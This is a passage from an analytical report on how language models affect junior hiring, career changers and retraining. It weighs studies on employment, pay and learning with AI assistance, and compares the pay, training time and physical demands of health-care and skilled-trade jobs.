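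Anders Humlum, who led the study of injured workers, and Emilie Vestergaard studied Denmark in a 2025 working paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, whose title summarizes their findings. According to Digital Applied, an International Monetary Fund analysis of Denmark also found no rise in overall unemployment. Junior hiring could still have fallen, because the drop could be too small to affect the average worker.

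Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was responsible for a decline in youth hiring, as MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports. The euro area's figures are harder to interpret. The European Central Bank (ECB) reports that employment growth among young workers has turned negative in recent quarters, while growth among those aged 25 to 29 has picked up. If employers were replacing junior office staff with LLMs, this should also have affected people in their late twenties, because many Europeans start professional work at that age.

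### Other reasons for weak junior hiring

Critics first pointed to interest rates. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms postpone expansion, and not hiring a trainee is easier than dismissing an experienced employee. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists explained the Stanford results this way soon after the results were first released in 2025. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, also examines this explanation.

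Higher interest rates can explain part of the shortfall in white-collar jobs and part of the general slowdown in hiring. They explain less well why young people in AI-exposed occupations fared worse than other young people. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction jobs, which have low AI exposure. The gap between the two groups of young people also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment by mid-2025, but found no evidence that it caused the initial rapid drop in hiring.

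The second common explanation is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. This fits the fall in white-collar employment since April 2023, especially at technology firms. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that tech employment expanded sharply in the early 2020s and has since softened. But only about one in ten young graduates works in tech. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate hardly changed when they left out computing jobs, and it was only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms.

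Their longer series, which starts in 2018, roughly separates the pandemic from what followed. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had more or less reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The remaining 17 points came after ChatGPT's release. The timing suggests that LLMs contributed, but the decline was already under way and might have continued without them.

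Other researchers put more weight on that earlier decline. Frank and co-authors (2026), cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that jobs exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT. Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings concluded, in a study reported by Money (2025), that it was too soon to blame AI because changes in the workforce predated its wide use. Trends that began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can explain why the decline started when it did, but not why the gap went on widening into 2026.

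Remote work is a more recent possible explanation. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, describes researchers' argument that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. This may be because beginners learn by sitting near people who know the job. If so, the same problem would affect a retrained 45-year-old, who also needs that help.

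Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that the link between AI exposure and employment was much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records as closely as they could, and still found that employers had hired relatively fewer juniors into exposed jobs. They also found slower employment growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people can rarely do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk. Remote work therefore cannot fully explain the slower growth in clerical jobs, though it may explain much of it in professional ones.

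Education makes the most difference to the results. The table uses the payroll study's estimates to compare employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Other factors taken into account | Difference in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| None | −18 points |
| Interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
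| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

The margin of error around the last figure is wide enough to include no difference. The table may mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young people in all graduate occupations, and that exposure scores partly reflect this. But if LLMs replace the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, their effect should appear in graduate occupations, and adjusting for education would remove some of the effect the study is trying to measure. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors treat the two estimates as a range, which seems right.

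Hiring and leaving rates have also fallen since 2022 across all ages and levels of exposure in the payroll data. When few people leave their jobs, few vacancies appear, and newcomers suffer most. This could explain a decline like Canada's and much of young people's difficulty elsewhere. The slowdown might also affect graduate occupations more, because people enter them later and more of them were still looking for a first job at 22. But the payroll study found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, where that reasoning does not apply.

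If a retrained worker cannot find a junior post, her best next step depends on the cause. If the cause is high interest rates or pandemic overhiring, openings should return, and she could take a temporary job and keep applying. If LLMs are doing the work that juniors used to do, waiting will not help, and she would have done better to train for something else.

### Programming

Programming was the best-known occupation to retrain into. Coding bootcamps, intensive courses that often last only a few months, promised career changers a way in. They depended on employers willing to hire junior developers without a computing degree. Junior developers did much of the work that LLMs now do well, such as writing small pieces of code to someone else's specification.

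Demand has held up much better for people who design software than for those who mainly write code. IntuitionLabs (2026), citing the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that US employment of programmers fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, while employment of software developers, whose work involves more design, fell by 0.3%. Some of this difference may be due to employers changing people's job titles, but that would be a harder way to explain the difference between younger and older developers. According to AI Directory, ADP's data show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20% below its late-2022 peak by July 2025, while that of older developers was flat or rising.

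Anthropic is an extreme example. Juniors' share of its new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% within a year, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026), which cites a staffing report that Anthropic published in October 2026. The number of juniors may still have risen, because the workforce was growing very fast. If the technical staff had doubled from 100 to 200 people, for example, the number of juniors would have risen from 21 to 28. Anthropic also uses its own models more heavily than most employers do, so its hiring may indicate what other software companies will do later, but it is weak evidence of what they are doing now.

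Computing students took about three years to react to AI. Gioino reports that US undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell 3.6% in autumn 2025 from a year earlier and 8.4% in spring 2026. In a survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, about 42% of bachelor's students said they had reconsidered their subject because of AI. A Goldman Sachs analysis that Gioino cites found that enrolment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10% in the 2025–26 academic year, the first in which the bank's economists saw students visibly reacting to AI in their choice of subject.

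Falling enrolment in computing reflects what students expect of the job market, and they may be wrong. It also means colleges will produce fewer computing graduates around 2030, so people who finish training then will face less competition for whatever junior jobs remain. Career changers who finish sooner will compete with the larger classes that enrolled before the decline.

Job prospects have probably worsened more for bootcamp graduates than for computing graduates. Both groups apply for junior developer jobs, and employers who can choose among unemployed graduates with four years of study have little reason to hire someone with a few months of training. But neither the payroll study nor the two Census papers identifies people who learned to program at a bootcamp, so the size of the decline is unknown. Per Scholas, the IT training programme in New York, had strong results, but these come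 from people who joined around 2004 and 2012 and so don't show how recent bootcamp graduates have fared.

Programming is also the field where AI's effect on jobs is hardest to separate from other causes. Tech firms overhired more than most, and a US tax change in 2022 stopped them from deducting software development costs immediately, which made developers more expensive to employ. Hill (2026) reasonably argues in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that the new evidence on college subjects strengthens the case that AI has played a part, but that the correction in tech hiring remains part of the explanation.

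### How many newcomers still get in

We can roughly estimate the fall in hiring from the fall in employment. Suppose that 40% of the young workers in an occupation leave it or turn 26 each year (we made up this figure for illustration). An exposed occupation that went from 100 young workers in November 2022 to 89 in June 2026 would still have hired about 35 a year, while a less exposed one that grew from 100 to 110 would have hired about 45. On this assumption, exposed occupations hired between a fifth and a quarter fewer young newcomers than if they had grown as fast as less exposed ones. If the rate were 20%, the reduction would be about a third.

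Office work has become much harder for young people to enter, but some still do, and LLMs account for an unknown part of the change. For those who get in, pay within their occupation seems to have fallen little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between AI exposure and young recruits' starting salaries, although their data leave out bonuses and shares. So far, employers have cut the number of beginners more than beginners' pay. The 13% drop in graduates' earnings is compatible with this, because it includes people who ended up in lower-paid occupations or firms.

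The position of older career changers is much less certain. In the payroll data, employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew about as fast in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. This is weak evidence about career changers, because nearly all of the people counted were probably already in their occupation or had experience of it. An accounting firm could keep all its 38-year-old accountants and stop hiring 38-year-old beginners, and the figure would not change. Starting pay rose slightly faster for older recruits in exposed jobs, but most of them were presumably experienced people changing employers.

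Training records could be better evidence on this question than payroll data sorted by age. The WIOA records that Hyman and colleagues studied end in 2023. The same records for people who finished courses in 2025 and 2026, split by age and by whether they trained for office work, would show how many displaced clerks still get professional jobs and what those jobs pay.

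## Whether language models make better-paid work easier to enter

Employers could hire fewer beginners while also requiring less training of those they do hire. If an LLM supplies knowledge that used to take years to learn, a displaced bookkeeper might need only a short course to do work that once required a degree, as David Autor hoped in his 2024 essay. That work might no longer pay well, though, because pay depends partly on how many people can do it.

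### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models what happens to an occupation when a machine takes over some of its tasks. In the model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks that the same person has to do. Most professionals file their own travel claims, for example, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. The model ranks tasks by the expertise they need and assumes that people can do any task up to their own level and none above it, so an accountant can greet visitors but a receptionist can't audit the accounts. Work that needs more expertise pays more because fewer people can do it.

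If a machine takes over the hardest tasks in an occupation, people who could not do those tasks can now qualify for it. More people enter, and pay falls. If the machine takes over the simplest tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

Losing the simple tasks in a job can shut some workers out, even though the hard tasks were there before. Autor and Thompson explain that workers then spend more of their time on the hard tasks. For example, an office that used to give its weakest clerk mostly filing would have nothing to give her once software did the filing.

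Their main example compares two clerical occupations that computers changed a great deal. Accounting software took over basic bookkeeping and left people to sort out discrepancies. Scanners and stock systems took over pricing and tracking and left people to count and shelve goods. The pay figures are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
| --- | --- | --- |
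| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million (−32%) | 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Average pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Average pay, 2018 | $18.17 (+39%) | $12.43 (−13%) |

In 1980, an accounting clerk who moved into inventory work would typically have gone from earning $13.07 an hour to $14.30. By 2018, the same move meant a pay cut of almost a third. Autor and Thompson argue that inventory work became easier to enter and worse paid for the same reason.

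The accounting column is less encouraging than it looks. The 39% rise covers only the people who held these jobs in 2018, after about half a million of the jobs had gone, so some of it may have come from less skilled, lower-paid clerks leaving. Autor and Thompson also concede that employment may instead have fallen because each clerk could do more and firms had only so many accounts to keep. They rule this out in their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. Either way, a bookkeeper who could not do the harder work had to look for other work.

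Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, since a pattern in two occupations could be a coincidence. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in each task description was, because rare words used mainly in one field usually signal knowledge that few people have. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18% and its employment tended to fall. When the requirement fell, pay fell and employment tended to grow. These are correlations over four decades in which much else changed. Online shopping, for example, must have created many stockroom jobs. But it is hard to explain by demand alone why pay and employment moved in opposite directions.

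They also found that occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink. LLMs can take over hard and easy tasks at once, so an occupation may come to require less expertise but also offer fewer openings.

### When easier entry still pays

A displaced worker can gain from a lower barrier if demand for the work grows along with the number of people who can do it. A standard simplified formula shows how much growth this takes:

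new pay = old pay × (D / S)^(1/ε).

D is the factor by which demand grows, S is the factor by which the number of workers grows, and ε measures how strongly employers respond to lower pay by hiring more people. Suppose, with invented figures, that an occupation pays $70,000, ε is 2, and an AI tool doubles the number of workers. If demand does not grow, pay falls to about $49,500. A bookkeeper who earned $45,000 before retraining for this occupation still earns slightly more, not counting the cost of her course. If demand also grows by half, the job pays about $60,600, well above her old pay. But if the tool quadruples the number of workers and demand does not grow, pay falls to $35,000, and she would have been better off staying a bookkeeper if she could.

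She also does better if the tool supports judgement that still takes training, because fewer new competitors can then enter the work. Autor and Thompson expect AI diagnosis to lower doctors' pay and possibly raise that of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, if regulators let them take on the work. The gain would go to people already working one level below the experts.

Early evidence from programming doesn't fit Autor and Thompson's model well so far. Writing routine code is a minor task for a senior engineer, who has more time for design once it is automated, but it is the expert part of a junior's job. Autor and Thompson therefore predict lower starting pay for juniors and possibly more of them, including people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills. The payroll records show fewer young software developers, and little sign that starting salaries have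 fallen in exposed occupations generally. Perhaps companies need fewer people to write code, and this has outweighed the effect of easier entry. It may also be too early to tell, since employers can stop hiring within a month but take years to redesign a job around a less qualified person.

### Experiments with less skilled workers

In the best-known study of LLMs at work, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as a company introduced an AI assistant. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30% to 34%, while the most experienced barely improved. Autor and Thompson think the assistant helped juniors master the job sooner.

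That helps new hires, but everyone in the study already had the job, and the gain was in output, not pay. If each agent resolves 15% more issues, a company can handle the same number with 13% fewer agents.

Other trials inside firms have found similar patterns. Among 758 management consultants, those who had started in the bottom half improved by about 43% and those in the top half by 17%. But all of them had passed the same hiring process, so the results provide little evidence about whether someone without the usual education could do the work.

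In an experiment, Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 to answer an email from a boss at an imaginary business, such as a food delivery service. Participants had to read a short report, work out what had gone wrong and propose a fix. About half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant built on GPT-4.1.

Without the AI assistant, people who had completed more than half of a college course scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less education, so the average member of the first group outscored roughly 70% of the second. With the assistant, the gap shrank by three-quarters, to 0.14 standard deviations. The less educated people who used the assistant also scored well above the more educated people who didn't.

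This is the strongest experimental support for Autor's hope, because it compares people whom employers would normally sort into different jobs. But it doesn't show that people can change careers. The task took only about ten minutes and needed no specialist knowledge, whereas a bookkeeper doing an accountant's work would have to know when the assistant got a tax rule wrong. The better-educated participants also lost most of their advantage, and the clerk model predicts that pay would fall when that happens.

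Some studies suggest the opposite. Cruces and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers got most of the productivity gains and beginners got little. They also cite a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, which is especially relevant here because it measured money. Access to an AI business adviser had no significant effect on average revenues and profits, but it helped entrepreneurs who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly.

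None of these experiments tested whether employers would hire or promote the less trained participants, or how much employers would pay them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that such results depend heavily on their setting and should not be generalised to the wider labour market.

Freelance contracts come closer to showing what clients do. The design blog UX Tigers describes an analysis by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA of 2.26 million contracts on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short jobs such as writing, accounting and translation. They found that credentials and reputation now count for less in hiring, as one would expect if clients thought an amateur using AI was good enough. But all 49,610 freelancers in the data were active before ChatGPT appeared, so they were not newcomers. Clients who care less about credentials may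 also be less willing to pay for them.

### What people can do without the tool

Retrained workers need to learn as well as produce work, and they can do one without the other. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, a three-month experiment in which a random group of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms got an AI drafting assistant. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, independent attorneys who did not know who had used the assistant rated that group's drafts 0.34 standard deviations higher after ten days and 0.38 higher after 90. Junior lawyers improved more than senior ones.

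Then everyone reviewed a patent draft without AI. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that the lawyers who had been using the assistant did better by 0.32 standard deviations. The advantage was concentrated among seniors, for whom it was 0.45 standard deviations. Juniors did no better on average, but they produced more good reviews and more poor ones. Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn AI's help into lasting skill.

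If that is right, it is discouraging for career changers, who lack the foundation. The evidence is thin, however. According to the Korean-language summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), 24 juniors took the test without AI, and only seven of them were in the comparison group. One or two unusual lawyers among those seven could have changed the result. The juniors were also qualified lawyers, far ahead of a displaced clerk. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* that Autor now warns young professionals about "the illusion of competence".

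Beginners can learn from AI in some conditions. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students randomly chosen to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays than the others when working without AI.

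How students used the chatbot seems to have affected whether their gains lasted. Most asked it to explain things, and they kept their gains. About 9% of AI users mainly had it write for them. They handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who had it write for them may have been less interested to begin with.

Results were similarly split in the Argentine experiment, where participants answered follow-up questions about the business problem after losing access to the assistant. The less educated group kept a small part of its gain (0.17 standard deviations). Participants who had relied heavily on the assistant and spent longer on the task scored 0.73 standard deviations above those who had relied on it little and finished quickly. Those who had relied on it heavily but finished quickly scored only 0.07 standard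 deviations above that same comparison group, although their original answers had been as good as those of the heavy users who spent longer.

Elsewhere, AI use has reduced learning. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and did not save significant time on average. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes chess learners who all received AI tips at key moments. Letting some of them also ask for help whenever they liked could hold back their progress, even when they knew the extra help was bad for them. Experienced people can lose skills too. Scientific American reports that Polish doctors became worse at examining patients with an endoscope after working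 with AI.

A randomised trial of law students is a counterexample. Students who used AI early in an assignment did better later, when they no longer had it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work, and that the effects of relying on AI for years remain unknown.

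These trials suggest that AI helps people learn when it explains and they do the work, but teaches them little when it does the work for them. A displaced worker may find it hard to use AI only for explanations, because she has bills to pay and can finish her certificate faster if AI does the work.

A tutor that withholds answers might solve this, but the trials have mostly involved young people. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi tested an AI maths tutor with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message the AI wrote and approved 76% with almost no changes. The pupils learned at least as much as those who chatted with a human tutor. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026), however, the participants were 131 adults, who did programming exercises with three AI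 tutors each. One tutor answered immediately, and another first replied with a question. Everyone had a tutor, so the experiment compares the designs with each other and not with an ordinary course.

Faster learning would make retraining worthwhile for more older workers. In the earlier invented example, a two-year course that cost $80,000 and raised pay by $8,000 a year broke even for people up to about age 48. If an AI tutor cut both the length and the cost by a quarter, the break-even age would rise to about 53. No trial covered here has measured such a saving for displaced adults, or followed people who learned with an AI tutor into jobs.

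Autor and Thompson put more hope in simulation, which lets people practise without risk, as pilots do. They cite research in which trainees learned manufacturing tasks far better with augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what they see, than in a classroom. They think such training would be most valuable for skills that AI can teach but cannot perform. Several large accounting firms have started to build simulated practice for their recruits, but The Signal notes that before the patent trial, the published results covered only user satisfaction.

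Someone also has to pay for the practice that junior jobs used to provide. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed. Autor and Thompson expect something like medical residencies or apprenticeships to replace the lost junior jobs if experienced workers become scarce enough. Some of these arrangements are unpaid, and others charge the trainee. A displaced worker with a mortgage probably could not accept those terms, though a 23-year-old living with parents might.

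### When AI can do the whole task

Most of these experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't. But an employer deciding whether to hire a newly trained person is increasingly choosing between that person with AI and AI alone.

Suppose an AI system working alone handles 60 of 100 cases acceptably (the figures are again invented). With a newly trained worker checking its output, it handles 80, and with an experienced worker, 90. A better system then handles 90 alone, 92 with the new worker and 97 with the experienced one. The new worker's results have risen from 80 to 92, so she would look more capable in an experiment. But an employer would pay for the cases she adds to what the system handles alone, and those have fallen from 20 to two.

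Even with older models, there are signs that people add little to the assistant's answer. In the Argentine experiment, 64% of those who used the assistant pasted its text whole into their answer. Among heavy users, people who hurried scored as well as people who took their time, so the extra effort made no measurable difference. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which was already well behind the leading models when the experiment ended in November 2025.

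Patent drafting shows how quickly the comparison can change. The lawyers' trial, registered in the AEA RCT Registry as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, ran between May and October 2025 and used AI as an assistant. A year later, *Vibe Patenting* (2026) tested systems that write the entire draft. It compared more than a hundred AI drafts, based on ten scientific reports, with the work of a skilled human drafter, and most of the AI drafts scored higher. Another AI model gave the scores and may have favoured writing like its own, so they do not prove that a lawyer would judge the AI drafts better. Still, the result suggests that a firm can already get a decent first draft without a junior to write it.

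Someone still has to decide what the client needs, catch the mistakes and take responsibility. Autor and Thompson's model depends on such work remaining, because it assumes that people must do whatever the machine can't. But a stronger language model's mistakes take more knowledge to catch. As language models improve, the remaining work may therefore increasingly favor experienced people over newcomers, the opposite of what Autor hoped for in 2024.

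Partnerships between people and AI can also be brief. In chess and Go, teams of a human and a computer beat either one alone until the programs improved so much that the human added nothing. Autor and Thompson think the same may be happening in customer service, the setting for the most encouraging early study. Most occupations should change more slowly, because they lack the fixed rules and clear winner of a game.

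Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, and less certain about 2040 and 2050. A 45-year-old who retrains now would expect to work until about 2046. If AI does much of the work in the new occupation, a six-month course that pays for itself by 2030 is a far safer choice than a degree that takes until 2040.

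## Who can still move up through health care, skilled trades and other work

Some jobs outside the office pay well and take only about a year to learn. Licensed practical nurses, who check patients' blood pressure, change their bandages and help them wash, typically train for a year. Their median pay was $64,400 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Licensed Practical and Licensed Vocational Nurses*. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 43-4051.00*, which uses the same official wage data, lists a median of $44,770 for customer service representatives. A displaced office worker who can no longer count on moving up into professional work might gain almost $20,000 a year by becoming a licensed practical nurse. But she would need savings to live on during the course, a college nearby and the physical strength for the work.

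### Who could cope with losing an office job

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of adaptive capacity, which estimates how well the workers in an occupation could cope with losing their jobs. It covers 356 occupations and about 96% of the US workforce, and combines four things:

- the typical worker's savings, minus unsecured debt and leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses
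- how closely the occupation's skills and activities resemble those of other occupations
- how many jobs per square mile there are in the places where its workers live
- the share of its workers who are 55 or over, which lowers the score.

For the second item, Manning and Aguirre compare the occupation with every possible destination and calculate

transferability = Σ(jobs × (1 + growth) × similarity) / Σ(jobs × (1 + growth)).

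Growth is the official projection to 2034, so jobs × (1 + growth) is the number of jobs expected in each destination that year. The result is an average similarity in which large occupations count most. Pay is not part of the calculation, so a clerk whose skills suit shop work scores well for transferability even if every shop job would pay her less than she used to earn.

Manning and Aguirre then convert each of the four measures to standard deviations above or below the average, and take the mean of the four. A hypothetical clerical occupation might be 0.2 standard deviations above average on savings, 0.4 below on transferability and 0.6 below on job density, with its high share of workers over 55 counting as another 1.2 below. Its mean is −0.5. If 80% of US workers are in occupations with a higher mean, the occupation scores 20 out of 100.

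The workers most exposed to AI are, on average, better placed than most to adapt, but they include a group with low adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, fewer than the 9.3 million expected if exposure and capacity were unrelated.

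| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity (0 to 100) | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries and assistants | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |

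The top three rows account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million workers. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86% of the 6.1 million are women. These workers' share of local employment is highest in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

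A small change in method could remove 3.8 million people from the total of 6.1 million. They are general office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance sales agents, who score between 22 and 24, just under the cut-off of 25. The book-chapter version of the paper by Manning and Aguirre covers 300 occupations and puts the total at 3.3 million. In both versions the group consists mainly of clerical workers, and that result is more reliable than the total.

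Some choices in how the index is built matter particularly for clerks. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, a comment on an earlier draft, points out that a home is many households' main form of saving. A 58-year-old secretary who has paid off her mortgage may be better able to afford a year at college than her bank balance suggests. Papanikolaou would also prefer to weight the four measures by how much each has helped displaced workers in the past, instead of equally.

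The index also contains no data on what people did after losing a job. It describes an occupation's average worker, so a 30-year-old clerk in Chicago gets the same score as a 60-year-old clerk in Laramie. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research behind the index concerns isolated layoffs. If many related occupations shrink at once, the number of openings may matter more than a worker's savings or age.

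In a study by Neffke and others, cited by Manning and Aguirre, displaced workers who moved into jobs demanding more skills caught up within seven years with what they would have earned in their old jobs, while those who moved into less demanding jobs never did. People who can get a more demanding job are probably more able to begin with, so others might not do as well if they made the same move.

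### Eleven million changes of occupation

Ramírez and colleagues at McKinsey estimate that about 11 million US workers, or 7%, may need a new occupation by 2035. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate. They judge each possible move by demand for the new occupation, the share of its skills that the worker already has, whether the move would preserve her pay, and how long it takes to get any legally required credential.

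By these criteria, about one in seven of the 11 million has a "direct" path. *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)* (Neely, 2026) describes this as a strong overlap in skills, no pay cut and less than six months of training. Another 41% would need up to two years of retraining. The remaining 45%, or about 5 million people, face large gaps in skills, lower pay or the need for further credentials.

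The one-in-seven figure includes direct moves at the same pay but excludes becoming a practical nurse, which pays far more than most clerical work, because the training takes a year. It therefore doesn't estimate how many workers could move into better-paid jobs. These results also come from a model, not from counts of people who moved.

The workers most likely to need a new occupation are the least likely to have a direct path. *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) reports that lower-paid workers are 7.6 times as likely as higher-paid ones to need a new occupation. Yet only about 10% of those earning less than $38,000 have a direct path, compared with almost 40% in the top pay bracket, according to *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers* (Gioino, 2026). That article also puts the chance of needing a new occupation about a fifth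 higher for Black and Latino workers than for White workers.

About 85% of growing jobs call for a credential. Catlin (2026), in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, a column written with Eric Kutcher, reports that the law requires the credential in 38% of growing jobs and employers merely prefer it in another 47%. Employers could drop their preferences, which would help a clerk who wants to become a project coordinator, but a clerk who wants to become a nurse or an electrician would usually still need a licence.

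Catlin's main example is an administrative assistant who becomes a project manager and earns considerably more. She already plans, schedules, coordinates and records decisions, and such tasks make up about 58% of a project manager's work. Many employers also want a bachelor's degree and a professional certificate, which could take her several years and cost thousands of dollars.

Automation may be a bigger problem for her than the degree. In the same column, Catlin estimates that automation could take over 80% of the hours people now work in office and administrative support. If software can plan and schedule for an assistant's department, it can presumably do so for a project manager too. The work left for the project manager would then be mostly the 42% that she has yet to learn.

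McKinsey expects about 770,000 people a year to have to change field, 3.6 times the historical average. Gioino notes that about 788,000 a year made similar moves between 2019 and 2022 without lasting damage, which is some evidence that the labour market can handle that many. But employers were very short of staff for much of that period, and many of those people probably moved because they had found better jobs.

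*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, is similarly reassuring about jobs in general. In its economic model, long-run unemployment stays below 6.5% even after extreme shocks, such as a 90% fall in the cost of adopting AI, partly because workers retrain. But unemployment can stay low while many workers move into worse-paid jobs, as when a customer service representative becomes a nursing assistant.

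### What the new jobs pay

The table compares four destinations with customer service. The pay figures are official medians for May 2025, and the nursing assistant figure includes orderlies.

| New occupation | Median pay | Change from $44,770 | Usual training | Licence | Physical demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered nurse | $97,550 | Up $52,780 | Two to four years of study | Yes | Long shifts on foot, moving patients |
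| Licensed practical nurse | $64,400 | Up $19,630 | About one year | Yes | Bending over patients; high injury rate |
| Electrician | $63,190 | Up $18,420 | Four- to five-year paid apprenticeship | In most states | Heavy lifting, digging trenches |
| Nursing assistant | $41,870 | Down $2,900 | 4 to 12 weeks | State exam | Lifting, moving and washing patients |

The electrician's pay comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, the length of the apprenticeship from SkillUp's *Electrician Salary* (2026), and the detail about trenches from Arizona State University's ASU for Life. The training time for nursing assistants comes from Chen's *How to Become a Nurse in 2026* (2026).

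Health care therefore includes both the best move in the table and the only downward one, so what a displaced clerk would earn there depends on which job she takes. Medical assistants earn $45,690, barely more than customer service representatives, though the job combines clerical and clinical tasks and may look like the natural choice for a clerk. Catlin puts 92% of health care support jobs in the bottom two-fifths of the pay range.

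Newcomers may not earn the median straight away, and the lowest-paid tenth of practical nurses earn less than $49,740. Suppose a 55-year-old customer service representative pays a hypothetical $10,000 for the one-year course and gives up a year's pay to take it, which leaves her nine years to work. By the payback formula, with interest at 4%, she breaks even if she earns about $52,400 as a nurse. If she earns the median, she comes out about $86,000 ahead. Practical nursing is therefore one of the few career changes that can pay off for someone in her mid-fifties, as long as she stays healthy enough to do the work.

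Registered nurses can qualify through a bachelor's degree, an associate's degree or a diploma, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Someone who cannot go without a wage while training for one of these could qualify as a practical nurse first, work for a few years, and then take a course to become a registered nurse, with each qualification raising her pay.

Apprentices are paid while they train, but not much at first. On unionised Long Island, first-year electrical apprentices get about 40% to 50% of the full rate, according to ULA Network. Suppose a former customer service representative starts at 45% of the national median, or about $28,400, and her pay rises in equal yearly steps to the full $63,190 in her sixth year. Over the five years of training, she would earn about $12,000 less than at her old pay, and she would make that up within the sixth year. If her only alternative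 was a shop job at $32,000, she would earn less as an apprentice only in the first year.

Truck driving, the most common job among people who had trained through WIOA, takes weeks or months to learn and requires a commercial licence. It is probably a step up for most customer service representatives. Hyman and colleagues found that training raised pay by less when people trained for AI-exposed occupations, and truck driving is not one of them. But many drivers spend nights away from home, so a lot of parents can't take the job.

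### From a desk to a ward or a building site

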